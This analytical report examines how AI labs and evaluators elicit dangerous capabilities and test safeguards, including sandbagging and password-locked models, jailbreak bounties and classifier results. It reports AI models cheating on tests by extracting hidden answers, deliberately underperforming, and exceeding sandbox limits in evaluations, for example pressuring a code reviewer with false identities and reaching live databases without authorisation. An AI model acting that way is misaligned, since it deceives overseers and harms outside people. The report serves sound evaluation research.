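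Many thresholds also refer to typical people. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to a novice, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For these thresholds, evaluators need to measure how much the model improves the performance of an ordinary member of the group. If novices complete 5% of the tasks alone and 35% with the model, while experts go from 65% to 70%, the novices gain 30 points and the experts only 5. The highest score in the trial still belongs to an expert with the model, so taking the maximum over people would lead the company to focus on the wrong group.

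The clearest case is AI research, where a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving "every OpenAI researcher" a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If one researcher found a way of working with the model that made her ten times as productive, s(c) would be very high, but the model wouldn't meet the threshold unless her colleagues could do the same. This threshold is much closer to usage-weighted aggregation than to a maximum.

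Reliability conditions have a similar effect, though its strength depends on how one reads them. In testing safeguards under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to show that attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" seriously dangerous information. A method that works 2% of the time is no threat if "consistently" refers to single requests, but if it refers to an afternoon's work by someone willing to try 100 times, the same method succeeds at least once in about seven cases out of eight. The policy deliberately set no exact testing protocol and let the pass mark depend on other factors, such as how quickly the company could respond.

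"Worst-case" accurately describes only one part of the procedure, which is taking the maximum over configurations that a realistic attacker could reach. Evaluators average over tasks within each configuration and often judge the result by its effect on an ordinary person.

### Why the measured maximum is wrong in both directions

Evaluators observe only the highest of several noisy scores from the configurations they tried, not M(B) itself. As an estimate of M(B), this score is biased downward by the limited search and upward by picking the highest of many noisy scores.

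How much testers learn from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a high-scoring configuration if one existed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that some feasible configuration scores above 50. If their search would find such a configuration 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If the search would find it 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

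*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a more general version. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure produces harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent attempts fail to produce harm, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. With 520 fixed prompts, and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 for the dangerous model and 1 in 2,000 for the acceptable one, the factor is 0.77, so even a perfectly clean result hardly moves the odds. If a skilled team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth. The fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that.

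Kaur uses these rates as illustrations and does not claim to have measured them for any real team. The formula explains why more testing does not always help. If a procedure succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a failure gives evaluators no information about which kind they are testing, however many times they repeat the procedure. The formula also shows that before relying on a negative result, a company would need to know how often its own testers find an ability that is really there.

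Even a good search can fail if the model is hiding what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests alone set no upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. If elicitation doesn't remove the concealment, a bigger elicitation budget should not help, though a more discerning evaluator might. The argument is about what is possible in principle and doesn't show that any present model conceals anything. If it is right, raising B has limits as a remedy, and a company that argues from behaviour alone is assuming that the model cooperates.

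Outsiders may also try harder than the evaluators did. thezvi argued that developers should account for this when setting their thresholds, as Google does with its alert thresholds. To handle this uncertainty, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The opposite error arises because evaluators pick the highest of several scores, and chance error has probably raised that score. Suppose they try 20 configurations that all have a true score of 45, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, roughly what 275 pass/fail tasks would give. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 5.6 points, too high. The evaluators would therefore report a maximum of about 50.6 on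 average, which is over the threshold.

The bias is larger when a test has fewer tasks. Long, realistic hacking tasks are expensive, so an evaluator may have only 30 of them. The standard error is then about 9 points, and the highest-scoring of 20 equally good configurations will look about 17 points better than it is. In practice the bias is probably smaller, because evaluators usually run every configuration on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all the scores together, so choosing the highest score doesn't add to that part of the error.

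Some evidence on how noisy such measurements are comes from research on refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 18% to 28% of prompts changed outcome when researchers altered the settings that control randomness. In the paper's own data, however, the overall rate of successful attacks varied by less than 1.5% across settings for each of twelve models, presumably because most of the individual changes cancelled out. This suggests that selection bias is a minor worry for large automated tests but a serious one when a conclusion rests on a few dozen tasks.

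Selection bias overstates the maximum and a limited search understates it, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Selection bias is easy to correct by running the winning configuration again on fresh tasks. In the example with 20 equal configurations, the second score would be about 45 on average, and the false alarm would usually disappear. A limited search is harder to correct because evaluators can't rerun a configuration that nobody thought of.

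### Is a maximum the right rule?

The best argument for taking the maximum is that attackers choose their configuration. The weights of 90% on plain chat and 0.1% on the fine-tuned agent describe customers in general, most of whom have no interest in hacking. Someone who wants to break into a company's network and can afford the fine-tuned agent will use it almost all the time, so his weight on the best available configuration is close to 1.

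This argument covers only part of the risk. The chance of a successful attack is roughly the chance that a capable attacker tries, multiplied by the chance that the attacker succeeds with the configuration they pick. The maximum doesn't measure the first factor, but it is a reasonable estimate of the second, if slightly pessimistic because real attackers also miss good methods.

Second, some harm cannot be undone. OpenAI tracks only dangers whose severe harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. The company can learn from averages after release if a chatbot gives bad tax advice, because it can notice the problem, fix it and compensate people, but it could not remedy a pandemic this way.

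The two possible mistakes, adding unnecessary safeguards and leaving a dangerous model unprotected, also differ in how much harm they do. Let K be the loss from adding safeguards and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected. If the safeguards work, a company minimising its expected losses should add them whenever the probability of danger exceeds K/L. If L is a thousand times K, it should act at a probability of 0.1%, and one reproducible score of 70 is far more than enough evidence. Ordinary weighing of probabilities therefore leads to the same action as taking the maximum, without a special worst-case principle.

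The main objection to taking a maximum is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Decision theorists have long argued about a similar rule, maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is dull and badly paid but close to home, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago. Because the plane might crash, under maximin she must take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash and however much she wants the other job, and for the same reason she could never cross a street.

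Harsanyi thought it irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on a very unlikely disaster. He accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but only when weighing outcomes by their probability would give answers as good or nearly as good. The calculation with K and L is one such case.

His objection would be decisive against a company that refused to release any model with a single score over 50, but the frameworks mostly work differently. At OpenAI's High threshold, a high score doesn't by itself rule out release. The company must have adequate safeguards first, and it considers likelihood when it assesses them, by evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" with those safeguards in place.

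I find this reply largely convincing, but it works only for models that reach the safeguard stage. If evaluators leave out the fine-tuned agent because they guess that few attackers would build one, the model passes at 45, and nobody estimates how likely the attack is or asks whether any safeguard would stop it. The reply is therefore strongest when B is generous, so that evaluators include improbable configurations and let people who can see the whole deployment discount them for being unlikely.

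The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for a narrower set of cases. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists Rawls's three conditions: the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and other choices could lead to outcomes she could hardly accept. Sunstein adds a restriction from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, that the threats must be realistic. Evaluators apply a similar restriction when they limit the maximum to a realistic attacker.

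Capability thresholds fit some of these conditions better than others. The outcomes are bad enough. Estimates of their probability are poor, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to count, but they are not wholly absent. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range and are rarely completely ignorant of the odds, though he does not see this as a reason to reject maximin. He also rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint presupposes the probabilities that are missing.

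The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein argues that eliminating every worst case associated with AI would mean giving up extraordinary benefits in health, safety and wealth. He suggests deciding whether to follow maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. If one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15, maximin favours the first, but choosing it is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters more than the difference between 10 and 15.

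Neither Harsanyi nor Sunstein considers an opponent who picks the worst case on purpose. In Harsanyi's example, nobody is trying to crash the plane to Chicago, and a crash stays unlikely however the passenger travels. An attacker makes the worst configuration more likely by seeking it out. This weakens Harsanyi's objection if the point is that the worst configuration makes up a small share of use, but not if the point is that there are few capable attackers.

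The answer to Sunstein's second question also depends on the threshold. At High, a false alarm leads to some delay and extra safeguards for the company, and to some refused requests for security professionals and biologists. These losses are real but modest compared with thousands of deaths. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt development, so one lucky score could stop a whole programme. The potential harm is also greater, so a company may still be right to act on the maximum, but it has much more reason to rerun the highest-scoring configuration first.

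## How close does elicitation get to the true maximum, and at what cost?

Nobody can measure a real model's elicitation gap directly, because that would require knowing the most the model can do. Researchers have instead measured how much particular techniques add to a model's scores. They have also hidden known abilities in models and checked how much of those abilities testers can recover.

### What better techniques add

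*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training, from prompts with worked examples to web browsers and agent scaffolds. Because different papers had used different benchmarks, the review converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

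Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. For example, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of maths and factual knowledge. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute the reviewers put at around $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by 100 or more.

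Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrower than those from more training. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and not much else. Developers have since built some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models, so the figures are a poor guide to how much can still be gained today.

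An overlooked technique with a gain of 20 would have used up the whole sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, at least on the tasks the technique helps with. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" to allow for such gains, with protective measures starting at a lower level of ability than the one considered hazardous.

Anthropic's early testers overlooked easy techniques, though its October 2024 review judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team then clarified in a public comment that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken it over one.

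Both versions supported the decision Anthropic made at the time, but they imply different things for later models. If the gap is small, the tests remain useful as models approach a threshold, but if the gap is large and the threshold is merely distant, the tests become unreliable as models get closer to it, when Anthropic most needs them.

### Recovering a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models whose maximum performance was known. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password and compared the resulting score to the model's score with the password.

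On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, but those from a subject that wasn't locked did little.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own maximum, however many demonstrations the researchers added. They pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests on Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

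The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in maths. The locked model was imitating a model so bad at maths that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Elicitation that relies on good demonstrations is a problem for the highest thresholds, because few people could demonstrate the attacks that OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers. Reinforcement learning may still work in cybersecurity, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. Biology has no equivalent quick check, so evaluators may have neither good demonstrations nor a reliable reward.

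*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering (altering the signals inside a model while it runs, without retraining it) could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

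Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works. They recorded a model's internal signals when it answered honestly and when it held back, and took the average difference between the two. Earlier researchers had pushed the signals in the honest direction by a fixed amount, whereas Le and colleagues set them to the value they have in honest answers. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means the model scored higher than it had with the password.) On Hofstätter and colleagues' own models, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap.

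In one closely examined model, accuracy stayed low until the signal had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, then rose steeply. An evaluator who applied a weaker version of the right method to such a model would see no improvement and might conclude that there was nothing to find.

Le and colleagues could not use the method to restore abilities in "circuit-broken" models, which have had extra training that disrupts their internal signals whenever the password is missing. The method also needs examples of honest behaviour, which the researchers got for the eleven locked models by supplying the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. It also reports a test without the password, in which the experimenters wrote the opening of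 the model's answer. This restored part of the ability and gave them an approximate honest example to work from.

Recovery rates near 100% are therefore less reassuring than they look. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a hidden ability is trivial to recover, success shows that the lock was weak and is little evidence that the method is strong. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in small models. Models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

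Experiments on locked models also cover only part of the elicitation gap. Greenblatt and colleagues designed the models to test whether evaluators can find abilities that the right prompt would reveal. The experiments can't measure how much a new scaffold or a long fine-tuning run would add, which is the kind of gain Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

### Models that hold back on purpose

A model might also underperform because it has learned to do so when it recognises a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research group FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team had to identify those two.

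The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three as underperforming. They then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

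Elicitation worked much better than detection. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was deliberately underperforming. It sometimes also improved the other models, which made the underperforming ones hard to identify. This matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is over a threshold, because the evaluator can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was low.

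However, training the models not to refuse did not remove the underperformance. A low-refusal variant only addresses open refusals, so an evaluator who relies on it alone could completely miss an ability if the model appears to try but gives a poor answer.

Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model with its own reasons to hold back. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how such a model might also resist reinforcement learning. If it recognised that the training was meant to bring out a dangerous ability, it could avoid showing that ability, and the evaluators would have nothing to reward. These experiments used models that researchers built to misbehave, and they do not establish how often ordinary models hold back.

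### How scoring changes the result

Even when a model performs at full strength, the result depends on what evaluators count as success. For example, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

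GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods not allowed in the task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
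|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's attempts were the same in each case. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. One problem is a shortage of hard tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so a few results can change the estimate substantially. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

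Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut, but counting it as success credits the model with days or weeks of skilled work that it did not do. Evaluators could learn more by removing the shortcuts and rerunning the tasks, though this would take more work for every affected task.

Whether an evaluator following a worst-case rule should take the largest figure depends on the threshold. In cybersecurity, finding and exploiting a fault in the test environment is itself evidence of the ability the evaluator is looking for, whereas in AI research, a stolen answer is weak evidence of whether the model could have produced the result.

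METR had to base its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on other evidence, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led METR to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so it did not think the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators' own choices can affect how much cheating they have to account for in scoring.

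### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation behind it. The same applies to system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to describe them and the tests run on them.

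In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation terms in Appendix 3.2 of the EU code. It found descriptions of elicitation for three developers and marked the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) "Not Mentioned".

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts and extra computation | Scaffolds and tools | Low-refusal variant |
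|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long virology questions; flexible limits in cyber tests | Scaffolds in cyber tests; tools in cyber and weapons tests | Yes, in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges; several in tests of self-improvement | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Yes, but the system card does not specify in which tests |
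| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 short or 16 long runs on machine-learning tasks | Scaffolds in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests; tools in cyber tests | None listed |

The differences make the companies' results hard to compare. If a model solves a challenge in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 46% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 12 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50. Two companies could therefore test the same model in good faith and report very different abilities.

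None of the three entries lists fine-tuning on worked examples of the dangerous task, which was the most reliable method in the experiments on hidden abilities. OpenAI's entry comes closest with "custom post-training", but its only example is a low-refusal variant. The institute recorded only what the companies had published, so they may do this fine-tuning without disclosing it, but an outsider has no grounds for assuming that they do.

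In 2026, METR reported that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models in those evaluations ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. They were not the low-refusal variants that Anthropic sometimes uses. Without this detail, a reader might assume that turning off the safeguards also removed the refusals.

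### When tests show more than users can do

Besides finding too little, evaluators may get results from a model that the people named in a threshold could not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

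The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. To complete the core sequence of tasks, a participant had to succeed at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

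The models' safety classifiers were off, so those filters do not explain the result. Turning off classifiers does not remove a model's training to refuse, so the models may still have refused some requests. The trial was therefore closer to a test of the models' abilities than of the products on sale, but it did not necessarily use low-refusal variants.

So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the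 odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

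The novices may not have known how to use the models to full effect. They had four hours of training with them, and 40% never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Those who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. Models often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials for cloning, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

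Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's High threshold for biology, concern how much a model helps novices. A high score on expert-written questions does not show that a novice could turn the answers into working cells, and Hong and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained people. A company that treats its highest benchmark score as a measure of uplift could therefore place a model over one of these thresholds too early.

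But the trial does not set an upper limit on uplift. Participants had ordinary access to general models, without the specialised scaffolding that a novice could download. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. They also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether current tests of chemical and biological capabilities underestimate or overestimate the risk.

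### What thorough testing costs

Trials like this one are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid time, and the researchers still had too few successes to answer their main question. By the time they published in February 2026, developers had released newer models. A company cannot run a trial like this before every launch, so it has to rely on cheaper tests and use occasional trials to help interpret the test results.

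Automated tests need less staff time but a lot of computation. A technique that makes a model 100 times as expensive to run raises the cost of every task by that factor, and repeated attempts multiply the cost again. People still have to check the output for cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In 2026, evaluators also found that running capable models with tools and without safeguards could itself be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

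In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm outside the test.

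The 10 runs do not give a rate that would apply elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, which made them appear to the model to have no permitted solution. In other runs, a model went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI concluded that it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved.

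Anthropic had discovered similar incidents a few days earlier. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

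The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but even a rare failure can become likely when evaluators run tests on this scale. The models in these six runs had kept their safety training, so refusal training was not enough to prevent the incidents. Low-refusal variants, which the strictest elicitation clauses call for, may need even stronger containment.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company restarted its internal tests after adding controls, and let outside partners resume theirs under new conditions. By default, tests now run without internet access. Partners should confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and use a monitor that can end a run if it exceeds its limits.

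Anthropic thinks cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause such incidents because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Evaluators want to elicit the same qualities when they look for a model's maximum capability. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It has since added a hacking task with no permitted solution to see what models do.

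The new controls may widen the elicitation gap. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model without it cannot look up a method or download a missing tool. Evaluators can supply tools in advance, but only those they think of. Runs that a monitor stops are also harder to score, because counting them as failures lowers the model's score for a restriction that a real attacker would not face. Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting stopped runs separately and, where safe, repeating them in a simulated network that contains what the model was trying to reach.

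## How is it decided that safeguards work, and what does production traffic add?

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough before releasing it. Evaluators have already tested the model at full effort by then, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have testers attack the safeguards. The companies count production traffic as one source of evidence among several. Attacks are the better way to find out whether a determined person can get through. Traffic mostly shows how often the safeguards block legitimate work and how the company handles the misuse it notices.

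### What the frameworks ask for

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had the most detailed requirements. To release a model that needed its third level of protection, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to show that it would find and fix any bypass promptly. For monitoring, it had to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, which made it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

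Four more criteria covered threat mapping, multiple layers of defence, reduced safeguards for trusted users, and models that run on another company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and the company had to renew its approval of the safeguards at least once a year.

The policy let fast repair make up for a bypass, which is reasonable as long as monitoring catches the attacks that get past the other layers. Monitoring may miss them, because a request that looks harmless may get past both the classifier that blocks requests and the one that reviews them later.

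In version 3.1 of its safety framework, from April 2026, Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their products or stealing their models' weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. That minimum is more concrete than a "strong argument", but it is based on an older system, and bypassing safeguards does more damage when the model behind them is more capable.

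OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. Its framework gives examples of evidence for three claims a company might make about malicious users. To support the claim that these users cannot get dangerous help, OpenAI can use expert and automated attacks, bounties, benchmarks, and the number of bypasses found in earlier deployments. For the claim that monitoring will catch them, it can measure how accurately each monitor detects attacks, how fast its staff respond, how long a known bypass stays open, and how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices. For the claim that only trustworthy people have access, it can widen access gradually and watch for abuse. The framework sets no required scores.

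The company has also abandoned a method from its 2023 beta, rerunning the capability tests with the protections switched on. It now calls that approach "flawed" but doesn't explain why. One problem is that capability questions aren't written to get past refusals. A model that declines every question about the dummy shop would score zero, even if it helped anyone who asked a little differently.

For models that reach a threshold for misuse, Google assesses the residual risk before external deployment. It lists factors that it "could take into account", including how well the safeguards withstand testing, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can already do, and how frequent and severe related events have been. If the data on past events suggest that people rarely attempt this kind of misuse, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong", and if attempts are common,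 they would have to be stronger.

How often incidents occur is useful evidence about common harms such as fraud, but the absence of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence about the very rare harms these frameworks address. Past attackers had less capable models, and the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Google's framework allows it to update its assessments after release based on what monitoring finds.

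None of the three companies specifies in its framework exactly how to run or report a safeguard test. AISI's safeguards team proposed a more uniform approach in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post introducing the paper, AISI justifies this approach by pointing out that clear problem statements and standard evaluations have helped other parts of machine learning to progress. AISI has also published an example safety case built on such evaluations in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

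### Attackers and saved attacks

Expert red-teaming comes closest to simulating a skilled attacker. A few specialists work on one system at length, sometimes with automated tools and knowledge of its defences. If they would probably have broken a weak system, their failure to break this one is good evidence that it is strong. But a small team can miss attacks that another team might have tried.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the bypasses they report. Involving more people produces a wider range of attacks, but participants may stop once they qualify for payment, and someone who finds a valuable bypass can keep it secret. In its plan for models that automate AI research, Anthropic aims to make its own red team better at finding bypasses than all its bounty participants combined, which suggests it does not think the team has reached this level yet.

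Developers can also save past attacks and measure a classifier's recall on them, meaning the share of dangerous exchanges it catches. They can repeat this test after every change to the classifier. The test's weakness is that the saved attacks stay the same, while real attackers adapt to whatever blocks them.

### Anthropic's classifier studies

Anthropic has published detailed figures on both attacks and production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used language models to generate training examples from it.

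They then invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unprotected model's typical answer. The researchers described the defences to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would usually get less feedback.

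Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, though nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

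One report seemed at first to have answered everything, because a fault in the deployment let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The safeguard failed even though the classifier worked, which is a reason to attack the whole deployed system as well as its parts.

These results come from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The study also reports that a later pair of classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but these covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty participants did not attack them. With the later classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of a constructed set of attacks, compared with 14% without them. The study therefore did not show that one system could both withstand months of human attack and leave ordinary users mostly undisturbed.

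Success rates on saved attacks also need a baseline. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the bounty attempts to a model without any safety training, which produced a sufficiently harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Many attempts had drifted from the original question, so they would have been of little use even against an unprotected model. With both classifiers on, the rate was 0.5%. The safeguards thus stopped roughly 97% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked (1 − 0.5/16), not the 99.5% that the 0.5% rate alone might suggest.

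In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured attacks and refusals on the same systems. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. A bypass counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
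|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
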